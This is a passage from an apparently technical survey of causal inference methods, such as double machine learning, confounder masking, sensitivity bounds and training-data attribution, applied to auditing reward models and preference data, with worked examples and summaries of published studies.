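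Zhang and Cai also propose a check on whether the representation is sufficient. If it is, the residuals of treatment and outcome should be independent, so dependence between them is evidence that the representation is missing something. The check assumes that the outcome contains noise unrelated to the text. A deterministic score has no such noise, so a representation sufficient in their sense would have to predict the score exactly.

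### Masking the attribute and erasing it

*The Confounder Trap* proposes removing the words that define the treatment before computing the representation. Suppose the treatment is positive sentiment and two reviews read "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" An embedding of the full sentences separates them by sentiment. An embedding computed with "loved" and "hated" masked can still distinguish the book from the movie, and the analyst needs that distinction if books and movies sell at different rates.

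The guarantee holds only if the masked text carries no information about the treatment beyond what the true confounders provide. The propensity given any representation of the masked text is then an average of true propensities. In the spelling example, the true propensities are 0.2 and 0.8, so any average of them stays within that range.

Erasing treatment information from a finished embedding can discard confounders, as subtracting the treatment from an embedding did in the spelling variant. LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, removes from a vector everything that linearly predicts the treatment. The erased vector is uncorrelated with the treatment, so by the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, adding it to a linear regression leaves the treatment's coefficient unchanged.

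The paper tested these options on 1,000 simulated collections of documents, generated from 20 topics with word frequencies based on news articles. Two topics contained the words that defined the treatment, and the true effect was 0.5. These are the AIPW results:

| Representation | Bias | Variance | Documents with propensity outside 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw difference) | 0.110 | 0.0026 | not applicable |
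| All topics | 0.020 | 0.0066 | 99.98% |
| All topics, treatment erased with LEACE | 0.110 | 0.0026 | 0.02% |
| Topics fitted after deleting the treatment words | 0.009 | 0.0029 | 1.7% |

Erasure produced the best overlap but removed none of the bias, so good overlap is not evidence that the confounders are still there. The estimator that used all topics did better than expected from its propensities, because the outcome regression had the correct form and could extrapolate. An analyst of real text couldn't count on the regression having the correct form.

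Deleting words also destroys context, so the version for language models replaces them with a mask marker during training. For estimation, the trained model takes the original text as input, because masked text could create a new leak. If treated documents contain one sentiment word and untreated ones contain none, the marker itself identifies the treatment.

A test of this version used about 13,500 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. Replacement alone was not the whole method, which also penalised propensities outside 0.1 to 0.9. For a binary outcome, average results over 100 simulations were:

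| Method | Bias, weak confounding | Bias, strong confounding | Propensities within 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.151 | 0.235 | not applicable |
| Masking with penalty | 0.029 | 0.100 | 96 to 98% |
| Masking without penalty | 0.036 | 0.052 | 26 to 27% |
| Penalty without masking | 0.098 | 0.144 | 76 to 79% |
| Gui and Veitch's estimator, trimmed | 0.051 | 0.049 | 2% |

Under strong confounding, the penalty improved the overlap figure but nearly doubled the bias, presumably because it removed some legitimate confounding information. At least 85% of the propensities in Gui and Veitch's estimator were exactly 0 or 1 before trimming. Once the researchers dropped extreme propensities, the estimator had little bias, but its estimates varied so much that its mean squared error under weak confounding was slightly worse than that of the raw difference.

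The simulation favours masking because the researchers extracted the confounders from the masked text, which guarantees that masking preserves them. It also used a treatment that a word list defines completely. An analyst studying formality could mask contractions and slang, but sentence structure would still reveal much of the text's formality. Length is even harder to mask because no set of words defines it. The penalty needs no word list, but on its own it removed well under half of the bias in these settings.

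### Fidelity and overlap in one figure

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, measure both sides of the choice between a rich representation and a sparse one. Their fidelity metric is the average squared error of the outcome model,

σ² = E[(Y − g(D, X))²],

and their overlap metric is the average squared weight that the estimator puts on a unit, which for the ATE is

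ν² = E[1 / (m(X)(1 − m(X)))].

The bias from omitted text is at most σν·C_Y·C_D, so smaller values of σ and ν tighten the bound. Here C_Y measures how much the omitted text would add to the outcome model, and C_D measures how much it would change the weights. The robustness value is the size of the estimate divided by σν. The omitted text can have reversed the estimate's sign only if C_Y·C_D exceeds this value.

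C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the omitted text explains. A deterministic score has no noise, so this share is 100%, and only C_D is unknown.

The metrics are easy to work out for the example with tone, spelling and worked examples, in the archive where examples are more common in formal responses:

| The representation records | Estimated effect of tone | σ² | ν² | Robustness value |
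|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 0.88 | 4 | 1.28 |
| Spelling | 1.2 | 0.24 | 6.25 | 0.98 |
| Spelling and worked examples | 1 | 0 | 6.79 | no limit |
| The full text | 0/0 | 0 | infinite | undefined |

With spelling recorded, C_D is 0.29, and the bound allows a bias of 0.36 when the actual bias is 0.2. The robustness values in the last column can rank representations in the wrong order, because they measure how much omitted influence an estimate could withstand, not how much there is. Adjusting for nothing gives a higher value than adjusting for spelling because confounding has inflated the estimate in the numerator, even though that estimate is much further from the truth.

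In a semi-synthetic test on Amazon reviews, Lin and colleagues adjusted for two to nine word categories. Adding categories improved fidelity, worsened overlap, brought the estimates closer to the truth, and raised the robustness value.

Their test on real text compared weight loss reported by Reddit users who took tirzepatide or semaglutide, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. Every 95% interval contained both the trial's result and zero, so the test could not confidently distinguish the representations. It did show that the number of dimensions is a poor guide to overlap, since the embedding model MPNet had a far worse ν² than BERT and RoBERTa, whose vectors are the same length. Compressing the MPNet and RoBERTa vectors to 200 dimensions moved both point estimates inside the trial's confidence interval.

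### The same leakage in images

A photograph's pixels determine its attributes, just as a text's words determine its tone. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data*, studied whether the skin tone of the person in an Instagram post affects the number of likes. They first simulated outcomes for real image features, after deliberately adding information about the treatment to those features. Standard DML, which adjusted for these leaky features, was less accurate than using no controls, with a root mean squared error of 0.317 compared with 0.168, averaged over seven true effects from −0.3 to 0.3.

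DICE-DML edits the skin tone in each image and trains an encoder to give the original and edited versions nearly the same representation. It then removes what still differs between the two representations and runs ordinary DML on the result. It uses no outcomes from the edited images, so unlike RATE, it doesn't treat an edited version as the missing counterfactual.

DICE-DML reduced the error to 0.052, and nearly all of the remaining error was bias (0.051). An ablation supports the objection to erasure. Removing the treatment direction without the adversarial training that separates treatment from background left a representation that predicted likes worse than the sample mean did. However, the errors in the ablation differed little, from 0.050 for the encoder without either component to 0.043 for the full method.

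On 232,089 real posts, standard DML estimated that darker skin reduced likes by 1,455, but its outcome model had an out-of-sample R² just below zero. DICE-DML estimated a reduction of 522, with an interval from a loss of 1,070 to a gain of 26, and its outcome R² was 0.63. The true effect is unknown. Although a poor outcome R² is a useful warning, a good one gives only limited reassurance, because a representation can predict the outcome well by encoding the treatment.

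The same approach could work for text. An analyst could use the rewrites that RATE compares directly to train an encoder to ignore tone, then adjust for the encoder's output when comparing the natural responses. The rewriter's mistakes would have a different effect here than in RATE, because if the rewrites also corrected spelling, the encoder would learn to ignore spelling too, and the adjustment would miss that confounder.

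### When the treatment is outside the text

Leakage does not explain every failure of DML on embeddings. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) rules it out in a simulation where the topic of the text is the confounder and the treatment is not part of the text, comparable to whether someone reads an article on a phone or a computer.

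The simplest setting used 18,331 newsgroup posts. Posts about computers had an 88% chance of treatment and all others had a 50% chance, so overlap was good. The outcome was the sum of 2 if the post was treated, 0.5 if it was about computers, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimators received the text but not the topic label.

The researchers compared ordinary embeddings with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an embedding as a list of features. Here the list had 128 features, with at most 32 active for any one text. The features often have a recognisable meaning, such as citing Bible verses. The nuisance models for DML were a linear regression for the outcome and a regularised logistic regression for the treatment. The alternative to DML was matching, which sorts each feature into a few bins and compares only texts that fall into the same bin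 on every feature.

| Confounder | Bias, unadjusted | Bias, DML on embeddings | Bias, DML on sparse features | Bias, matching on sparse features | Coverage, matching | Treated texts kept by matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer topic | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 91% | 0.29% |
| Religion topic | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 92% | 0.40% |
| Computer, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.021 | 95% | 0.30% |
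| Five labels that can overlap | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.132 | 0.034 | 92% | 0.25% |

DML's 95% intervals did not contain the true effect in any row, with either representation. This can happen even when the bias is only 0.048, because with this much data and so little noise, the standard error of a well-adjusted estimate is roughly 0.005. The estimate is then almost ten standard errors from the truth, though it is still accurate enough to show whether the effect is nearer 2 or 1.

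Matching's coverage is less impressive than it looks because its intervals were wide. It discarded more than 99% of the treated texts, leaving only a few dozen in the newsgroup settings. For the computer topic, matching and DML on the same features were about equally accurate, with root mean squared errors of 0.0485 and 0.0480, but only matching's intervals were wide enough to reflect the uncertainty in its estimates. Matching also estimated the effect for a tiny, unusual part of the archive. This does no harm here because the effect is 2 for every text, but it would matter if the effect varied.

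Matching only on the sparse features that best predict the treatment made it possible to keep more of the treated texts for the computer topic, 15% in all. The bias hardly changed, at 0.031, but the extra data narrowed the intervals and coverage fell to 65%. For the religion topic, matching on the selected features kept 82% of the treated texts and raised the bias from 0.006 to 0.039.

The last row of the table comes from 62,007 European Union laws, each of which could have several labels. Zhong and colleagues found that the outcome model had not converged. They suspect that some combinations of labels had too few treated or untreated laws to compare, even though both occurred. Matching drops such combinations, while DML extrapolates across them without warning.

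The researchers suspect that embeddings did so much worse than the sparse features derived from them because sparse features present the topic in a form that simple learners can pick up. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) also found that the learner matters. In a simulated online labour market, DML with gradient boosting on text embeddings still had a bias of about 24%. The paper attributes this to decision trees approximating smooth functions in steps, and recommends neural networks instead. On this account, the problem is approximation error in both nuisance functions.

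The learner's failure to find all of the confounding may not be the whole explanation. Partial adjustment would normally leave the estimate between the unadjusted figure and the truth, but in every row DML on embeddings was further from the truth than the unadjusted figure. Poorly behaved propensities might be involved, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

All of this would be harder if the treatment were an attribute of the response, because the representation could then encode the treatment as well. Sparse features might help, since an analyst could look for the ones that describe formality and delete them, much like masking words. But the selection step that Zhong and colleagues use would have to change, because it keeps the features that best predict the treatment, and those would include the ones that encode the attribute.

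### A test with a known answer

None of these studies used reward model scores. The closest simulation, in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, supplies length and quality as separate numbers, so it does not need to extract a confounder from text that also contains the treatment.

Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, offer a model for a better test. They asked people to write political arguments with or without intellectual humility, which includes admitting uncertainty and respecting the other side. Other people then edited each argument to reverse its humility while keeping everything else the same. The difference between the original and edited versions served as the true effect. The final data contained 1,830 texts and 6,994 evaluations by readers. Readers also rated humility, and their ratings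 showed that some edits had moved it in the wrong direction.

They then created confounding by selecting texts based on how respectful readers had found them and adjusting some outcomes to match. Two estimators based on language models, including Gui and Veitch's, failed to recover the true effect. Weighting by propensities estimated from word counts almost always succeeded, but regressing the outcome on the same word counts did not, so using a simple representation did not guarantee success either.

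A reward model would make this design easier to carry out, because it can score both versions of every response. The analyst would hide one version from each pair, choosing which to hide so that tone correlates with some other feature, and then apply the adjustment methods only to the remaining responses.

The analyst can also plant effects by adding a bonus to the reward model's score. Suppose the bonus is 1 point and the archive is the original one, in which 80% of clean responses and 20% of misspelled ones are formal. The rewriter corrects all spelling, and RATE compares its two rewrites. The estimated effect of tone should then change as follows:

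| What earns the bonus | Correct change | No adjustment | Adjusting for spelling | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean spelling | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal tone and clean spelling together | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |

A bonus for tone alone is useless as a test because even an analyst who adjusts for nothing would pass. A bonus for spelling can test whether the representation captures spelling, because any change in the estimate is confounding that the representation missed. The combined bonus breaks RATE's additivity assumption, and adjustment passes only if its representation captures spelling but not tone.

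Comparing all three on a public reward model, with an embedding in place of the spelling column, would require no retraining or human labels. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

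## Whether the causes of both treatment and outcome are all measured

An auditor who plants a bonus in a reward model knows exactly which feature earns it. In an ordinary archive, the confounder may be something nobody recorded, and Neyman orthogonality gives no protection against that. Let H be a hidden variable that also affects the outcome:

Y = θD + g(X) + γH + U.

The learners can predict the outcome and the treatment only from X. Write H̃ for the part of H that X cannot predict, and V for the treatment residual. If the learners miss their targets by λh(X) and λk(X), the expected value of the estimating equation at the true θ is

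γE[H̃V] + λ²E[hk].

Orthogonality removes every term proportional to λ, but the term γE[H̃V] does not contain λ. It is therefore as large with perfect learners as with poor ones, and more data will not shrink it.

Fuhr and colleagues add that a researcher can also go wrong by including a variable that should be left out, and cannot use the data to test directly for either mistake.

### Controls that create bias

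DML assumes unconfoundedness, so its capacity for hundreds of covariates is no reason to believe that the assumption holds. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, call it circular to justify the assumption by including every available covariate. A long list of covariates is also more likely to contain bad controls, which are variables whose inclusion creates bias.

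A variable can be a bad control even if the treatment does not affect it. Suppose half of a platform's authors have editorial training, which makes them write formally. Half also know their subject, whether or not they have this training, and that knowledge makes them include a worked example. A reward model gives 1 point for the example and nothing for tone. Formal and informal responses both average 0.5 points, which correctly suggests that tone has no effect.

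Suppose the platform marks an author as verified if they have either the training or the knowledge, and the analyst adjusts for this label. Verified authors who write informally lack the training, so they must know the subject. Their responses therefore average 1 point, while formal responses still average 0.5. Unverified authors all write informally, so there are no formal responses to compare theirs with. The adjusted effect of formal tone is therefore −0.5, even though the label existed before the response and did not influence it. Epidemiologists call this structure an M-graph, after the shape of its diagram.

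Hünermund and colleagues also consider mediators, through which the treatment affects the outcome. Adjusting for a mediator leaves only the direct effect. If a hidden variable affects both the mediator and the outcome, even the estimate of the direct effect is wrong.

They simulated these cases with 1,000 observations, 100 covariates and a true direct effect of 1. Their version of DML used the lasso to find the covariates that predict the outcome and those that predict the treatment, then put both sets into an ordinary regression. The remaining covariates were irrelevant. The average bias over 10,000 runs was:

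| Role of the relevant covariates | 1 relevant covariate | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine confounders | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| M-graph | −0.054 | −0.120 | −0.134 |
| Mediators (direct effect) | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Mediators with a hidden common cause (direct effect) | −0.134 | −0.534 | −0.728 |

One bad control among a hundred covariates biased the estimate by 5 to 13%. DML searches for predictors of the treatment to find confounders that an outcome model would miss, but this search also finds bad controls. In the M-graph with ten bad controls, DML typically selected all ten and a lasso on the outcome alone typically selected five, yet the two methods had almost the same bias. The size of the bias depends on the design, which made the covariates strongly correlated with the treatment, but the bias remained substantial when the researchers varied those correlations.

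Hünermund and colleagues' real-data example is the gender wage gap in six waves of a US household survey between 1981 and 2011. An earlier study had left out marital status because it probably responds to the same influences as women's decisions about work. When Hünermund and colleagues added it to the covariates, DML selected it in every wave, and the estimated gap was on average 10.6% larger than in the ordinary regression without it. Nobody knows the true gap, so the comparison shows how sensitive the estimate is, but not which version is right.

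### Holding length fixed while measuring detail

Audits of reward models often control for length, which is a bad control for the effect of detail. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for each supporting fact, 0.5 for each step of explanation, and 0.01 for each word. Each fact or step takes 30 words, and the numbers of facts and steps vary independently. Adding a fact raises the score by 0.5 points directly and 0.3 through the extra words, for a total effect of 0.8. Regressing the score on the number of facts alone gives 0.8.

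Adjusting for length as well gives an effect of zero. Among responses of equal length, one with an extra fact has one fewer step of explanation, and the points gained for the fact cancel those lost for the step. The adjustment removes both the 0.3 that comes through length and the 0.5 that does not, because steps of explanation affect both length and score. Adjusting for the steps too would recover the 0.5, provided length also varied for other reasons, such as padding.

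Whether to adjust for detail depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer who intends to ask for more facts needs the total effect, 0.8. One considering a length penalty needs the effect of extra words with the content unchanged, so the analyst needs to adjust for detail as a confounder.

In a study of job training, dates help the analyst rule out variables that came after the treatment. Length and detail appear in a response together, so the analyst has to decide whether changing one would change the other. An analyst who controls for an embedding of the whole response makes this decision by default, because the embedding usually encodes length along with everything else.

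### DML against 663 advertising trials

Comparing an adjusted estimate with the result of a randomised trial can show how far the estimate is from the truth. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) made this comparison for 663 Facebook advertising campaigns, with about 7.9 billion user observations in total.

Each trial randomly divided the target audience into a test group, which could see the advertisement, and a control group, which could not. Many people in the test group never saw it, because Facebook's auctions decide who sees which advertisement. Comparing the two groups and adjusting for the share of the test group that saw the advertisement gives the true effect on those users. To imitate an advertiser without a trial, the researchers then compared exposed and unexposed users within the test group alone. They used DML to adjust for more than 5,000 features, including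 age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of each user's response.

Most trials measured several outcomes, giving 1,673 effects to estimate. The table reports lift, the percentage by which the advertisement increased conversions (such as purchases) among exposed users. Matching here means comparing users with similar propensities:

| Outcome | Median lift, trial | Median lift, DML | Median lift, matching | Median absolute error of DML, percentage points |
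|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 |
| Intermediate steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 |

For example, suppose 1.29% of the users exposed to a campaign convert and 1% would have converted anyway, a true lift of 29%. If the estimated lift is 83%, the adjustment has put the share who would have converted anyway at only 0.70%, because it underestimated how interested these users already were.

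The DML and trial results differed significantly in about 75% of cases. DML was still closer to the trial than the raw comparison was in roughly four out of five cases, and in more than half it removed at least half of the raw comparison's error. DML is therefore useful if the alternative is no adjustment, but an advertiser deciding whether a campaign pays for itself needs much smaller errors.

Gordon and colleagues believe this is "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". Whenever Facebook has space for an advertisement, it runs an auction using information about the user at that moment, most of which it does not keep for later analysis. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the researchers could not rerun DML with the missing data. Their learners were also imperfect, and their propensity models varied widely in accuracy.

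In a well-known 1986 study, Robert LaLonde compared participants in a job-training experiment with people from separate surveys, many of whom would never have needed the training. Gordon and colleagues compared people whom the same advertiser had targeted on the same platform during the same campaign, and the errors were still large, so drawing the comparison group from a different population cannot explain them.

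The trials are a stronger warning about human votes than about reward model scores. A person's choice between two responses, like a decision to buy, depends on circumstances that no platform records. A reward model computes its score from the text alone, so a hidden variable can confound the score only through text that the analyst's representation leaves out.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

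Analysts who cannot rule out a hidden confounder can still ask how much damage it could do. For the partially linear model, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, prove that the size of the bias is

|ρ| × √(R_Y² × R_D² / (1 − R_D²)) × S.

Here R_D² is the share of the treatment's remaining variation that the hidden variable explains, after adjustment for X. R_Y² is the corresponding share for the outcome, after adjustment for X and the treatment. S is the typical size of the outcome's residual divided by that of the treatment's. The analyst can estimate S with DML but has to use judgement for the other quantities. Setting each of these to the largest value the analyst considers plausible gives an upper bound on the bias.

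The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the outcome regression and in the treatment weights. It can be zero even when the hidden variable explains all the variation in both treatment and outcome. Chernozhukov and colleagues give the example of a normally distributed H with mean zero, where D = H² and Y = θD + H. Omitting H does not bias the estimate of θ, because H and H² are uncorrelated. Setting ρ to 1 gives the worst-case bias.

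The original spelling example is such a worst case when spelling is left out. The typical residuals are 0.8 for the score and 0.5 for tone, so S is 1.6. Spelling explains all of the score's remaining variation and 36% of tone's. The formula gives √(0.36/0.64) × 1.6 = 1.2, which equals the surplus in the raw difference.

Now take an audit with an estimated effect of 0.30 points and residuals of 1.0 for the outcome and 0.4 for the attribute, so that S is 2.5. The largest possible biases are:

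| Share of the attribute's remaining variation explained | 5% of the outcome's explained | 10% explained | 100% explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

If the outcome is a human vote, which is partly noise, an analyst might defend a ceiling of 5 or 10%, and the true effect would then be positive throughout the table. The last column applies to a reward model's score, which is deterministic. In the worst case, omitted text that explained 1.4% of the attribute's remaining variation could account for the whole estimate. Ruling that out would require an argument about ρ, such as evidence that the omitted features correlated with the attribute add little to the score.

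A natural way to choose the percentages is to see how much the measured confounders explain and ask whether a hidden one could explain more. Other sensitivity analyses limit the factor Λ by which a hidden variable could change any unit's odds of treatment. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that this assumption is stronger than necessary, because the bias depends on averages, not on the most extreme unit. They also show that, in the partially linear model, a limit of Λ implies that R_D²/(1 − R_D²) is at most (Λ − 1)²/(4Λ). If Λ is 1.5 and the score is deterministic, the bias in the audit is at most 0.51.

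The bound limits how far the estimate can be from the one the analyst would get by also adjusting for the hidden variable. It cannot correct an analysis that holds a mediator fixed. In the example with facts and steps, adjusting for another covariate would not recover the 0.3 points that come through length.

### Confounders measured with error

Some confounders are measured only with noise. Response quality is an important example, since analysts usually rely on a grade from a person or a language model. Adjusting for an imprecise grade removes only part of the confounding.

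Suppose true quality Q has variance 1, the treatment is 0.5Q plus noise of variance 1, and each unit of quality raises the outcome by 1. Leaving quality out biases the estimated effect by 0.40. Adjusting for the grades reduces the bias to 0.095 if 80% of their variance reflects true quality, and to 0.22 if only half does. Neither a larger sample nor cross-fitting reduces these biases.

*Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (Song and Hong, 2026) studies this problem for psychological traits such as self-efficacy, which researchers measure by combining answers to several questionnaire items into one score. If the items fit a standard measurement model, researchers can use the correlations between them to estimate how much error the combined score contains. The method subtracts this error variance from the corresponding part of the DML equation. In the made-up case with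 80% reliability, the grades have variance 1.25, and subtracting 0.25 leaves 1, the variance of true quality.

Song and Hong tested the method in 12 simulated settings with a true effect of 0.30 and 1,000 samples per setting. Without the correction, the bias ranged from 0.028 to 0.118 and did not shrink as the sample size grew from 500 to 5,000. They report that at 5,000 observations, the uncorrected 95% intervals had zero coverage. This is plausible in the worst setting, where the bias was nearly eight times the standard deviation of the estimates, but it can't be true in the mildest, where the ratio was below two.

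The correction removed 66% to 95% of the bias and raised coverage to between 87.2% and 93.6%. The remaining shortfall came from the learners. A flexible learner partly fits the measurement error in its training data, and tuning the learners for the treatment, outcome and trait scores differently leaves further bias. The version that Song and Hong recommend tunes all three together and subtracts the fitted noise, which gave coverage between 93.4% and 96.2%.

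The result depends on the measurement model, because the corrected equation is orthogonal to errors in the learned functions but not to errors in the estimated noise variance. When the simulated measurement errors were strongly correlated with the treatment, the corrected estimate was worse than the uncorrected one.

That failure is a risk with language-model graders. If a grader gives formal answers higher marks for accuracy than they deserve, its errors are correlated with tone. Asking the grader several questions wouldn't reveal the problem, since the same bias could affect all its replies. Comparing its grades with an independent test of correctness would be more informative.

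### What a reward model responds to and what people prefer

An audit can describe a reward model accurately and still be wrong about people's preferences, because the reward model learns the confounding in its preference data. A user's tastes often affect both the prompt they write and the judgement of the responses. The annotator's instructions and the selection of responses for comparison can also affect the choice. For example, if the detailed responses mostly come from a stronger language model, people may choose them because they are correct rather than because they are detailed.

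Suppose experts choose the more detailed response 80% of the time and novices 30% of the time, whatever the topic. Experts write 90% of the technical prompts and novices write 90% of the everyday ones, so the detailed response wins 75% of comparisons on technical prompts and 35% on everyday prompts. A reward model given only the text learns to add 1.10 points for detail on technical prompts and subtract 0.62 on everyday ones.

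An audit that reports these two figures is correct about the reward model. Rewriting a prompt from everyday to technical would change how much the reward model favours detail, but not what the person asking prefers. If novices later write half of the technical prompts, only 55% of the people writing technical prompts will prefer the detailed response, but the reward model will still behave as if 75% did.

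The user's identity therefore does not confound the score once the analyst has accounted for the text. Whether it confounds the votes depends on how the dataset was made. If a language model sampled both responses from the prompt alone, the user's tastes are unrelated to which responses appeared, among comparisons with the same prompt. The votes then reflect the average preference of the people who submitted that prompt, although other features of the responses can still confound the effect of any one attribute. If people wrote the responses for a particular community, that community may have influenced both the responses and the votes.

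### Proposed corrections for preference data

One proposal adjusts for recorded context during training. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They want the preference that would result if context had no influence on which prompts and responses occur:

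P(y₁ preferred | do(q, y₁, y₂)) = Σ_c P(y₁ preferred | q, y₁, y₂, c) · P(c),

where q is the prompt and c is the context. In the example with equal numbers of experts and novices, this average is 55% for both kinds of prompt. The formula requires that c includes every confounder. For one dataset, c is whether annotators were working on helpfulness or harmlessness. For another, it is which of 18 Reddit communities a post came from.

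The published algorithm does not clearly make this adjustment. It adds sampled contexts to every prompt, including contexts the pair did not come from, and keeps the original vote. In the example, it would label each technical comparison once as an expert's and once as a novice's, with the same winner both times. The policy would learn 75% under both labels, so the average would still be 75%.

Averaging over contexts is also questionable when a context defines the judge's task. Le and colleagues' example of a typical harmlessness prompt is a request for instructions on hacking a phone. If the contexts are weighted equally, annotators judging helpfulness would supply half of the target preference for that prompt, though they may never have seen one like it.

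In tests with three small language models, the method ranked 58.2 to 64.5% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 57.4 to 60.6% for ordinary DPO. When a language model judged the policies' answers against the preferred responses in the datasets, the new method's win rate was 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points higher than DPO's in five of six settings and 0.7 points lower in the sixth. Neither measure tests for confounding. The held-out pairs come from the same people and communities as the training pairs, so a model that relies on the confounding can do well on them.

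Two different methods are called CausalRM. One, from *CausalRM* by Wang, Pan and colleagues, learns reward models from observational user feedback, which is cheaper than feedback from annotators working under controlled conditions. Users choose when to give this feedback, so its absence may also be informative. The other, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), divides a reward model's internal representation into factors that should determine the score and factors that should not, and uses adversarial training to suppress the latter. This addresses shortcuts such as length, but it does not supply information about a judge or user whom the dataset never identified.

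*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the method closest to DML. It estimates how often people would prefer a new policy's responses to those of the reference policy that produced the data. It predicts this rate with a preference model, then uses the observed votes to correct the model's errors, giving more weight to responses that the new policy would produce more often. The preference model serves as the outcome model in AIPW and the reference policy as the propensity, so the estimate is doubly robust.

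In a test with film reviews, where the true preference rate was 0.681, the researchers replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with an untuned language model, or both. The error became small as the sample grew when one component was correct, but hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons when both were wrong. The researchers also trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o chose the new method's summaries over those of seven DPO variants in 57.5 to 98.5% of comparisons.

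These results support the claim that the method protects against a wrong preference model or reference policy, but it does not protect against hidden differences between users. In the archive of experts and novices, the estimated preference for detail on technical prompts would be 75% even if both the preference model and the reference policy were exactly right. That estimate is correct for the people who wrote those prompts, but 20 points too high for a new population in which half are novices.

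## Whether training data and reward signals can be treated as treatments

An analyst studying a finished reward model can treat each response as an observation, but when the question is about training, each observation is a whole training run. The treatment D is 1 if the run includes a certain block of data, or gives a certain reward term its normal weight, and 0 otherwise. The outcome Y is a measured behaviour of the trained model, such as the points it gives for length or the share of its answers that flatter the user. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) uses this setup for whole stages of training. Each run produces one value of Y, so a developer with one trained model has a sample of size one, however many examples the model was trained on.

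The estimand also depends on how the developer would carry out the change. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) defines an influence by the behaviour measured, the intervention on the data, and the training process that follows. Retraining from scratch without a block of data and briefly updating the finished model to undo that block are different counterfactuals, and their effects can differ.

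### Examples in one run are not separate units

If the outcome is the reward model's overall length bias, all 50,000 preference pairs in one training set have the same outcome. They can't be treated as 50,000 observations, because a regression would have no variation in the outcome to explain.

Some outcomes do belong to a single example. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, study memorisation, which they define as the causal effect of including a document in the training set. The outcome is a score for how familiar the model finds that document, such as the probability it gives to the text. They compare three designs:

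- Train many models, and decide by coin flip whether each one sees a certain document. This is a randomised trial.
- Train one model, and decide by coin flip which of many documents it sees. This is a randomised trial with interference, because each document changes the model that produces all the other documents' scores.
- Take a finished model, and compare documents it trained on with documents published later. This is an observational study with both interference and confounding, because newer documents differ in topic and style.

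In the second design, the difference in average scores still estimates the right effect, but the scores depend on one another, so adding documents is not guaranteed to bring the estimate closer to the truth. Even and colleagues restore that guarantee by assuming the training algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing one example changes the model's loss only slightly. In the third design, they also adjust for differences between the two groups of documents.

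That adjustment resembles DML with training data as the treatment. It works because each document has its own outcome. Flattery has no separate outcome for each document, since many examples produce it together. This leaves only one measurement of flattery, and neither stability nor adjustment can provide more.

### Training on random subsets

The direct solution is to train more models. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For each test image, they recorded the margin between each network's score for the correct label and its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a linear regression of this margin on 50,000 indicators, one for the presence of each training image.

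These regressions, called datamodels, predicted the margins of networks trained on new random halves. The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset.

Because the researchers chose the subsets at random, every image had a propensity of 1/2. Nothing about an image can confound its effect, and the analyst doesn't need to learn a treatment model. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the average difference between runs with and without an image is an average treatment effect, as defined in causal inference. They also prove that, as the number of runs grows, ordinary least squares gives the same effects up to a constant factor.

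The predictions were also useful for subsets that weren't chosen at random. For 300 test images, the researchers used datamodels to choose training images whose removal should cause a misclassification. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough. The researchers confirmed more than 90% of the 300 predictions by retraining.

The same design would suit a reward model. A developer could divide the preference data into 50 blocks, each of which might contain the pairs from one annotator or one source. The developer could then train reward models on random halves of the blocks and measure each model's length bias by rewriting responses twice. Regressing length bias on 50 indicators of which blocks each model was trained on would estimate how much each block contributes to the bias.

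The result still depends on what else is in the training set. *Simfluence* (2023) stresses that many training examples carry the same information, so the value of one depends on which others are present. Suppose a behaviour appears whenever the training set contains at least one of k identical examples. Removing all k always eliminates it, so the effect of the group is 1. If each example is included independently, the average effect of a single copy is:

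| Identical copies | Removing one from the full data | Random halves | Random tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.39 |

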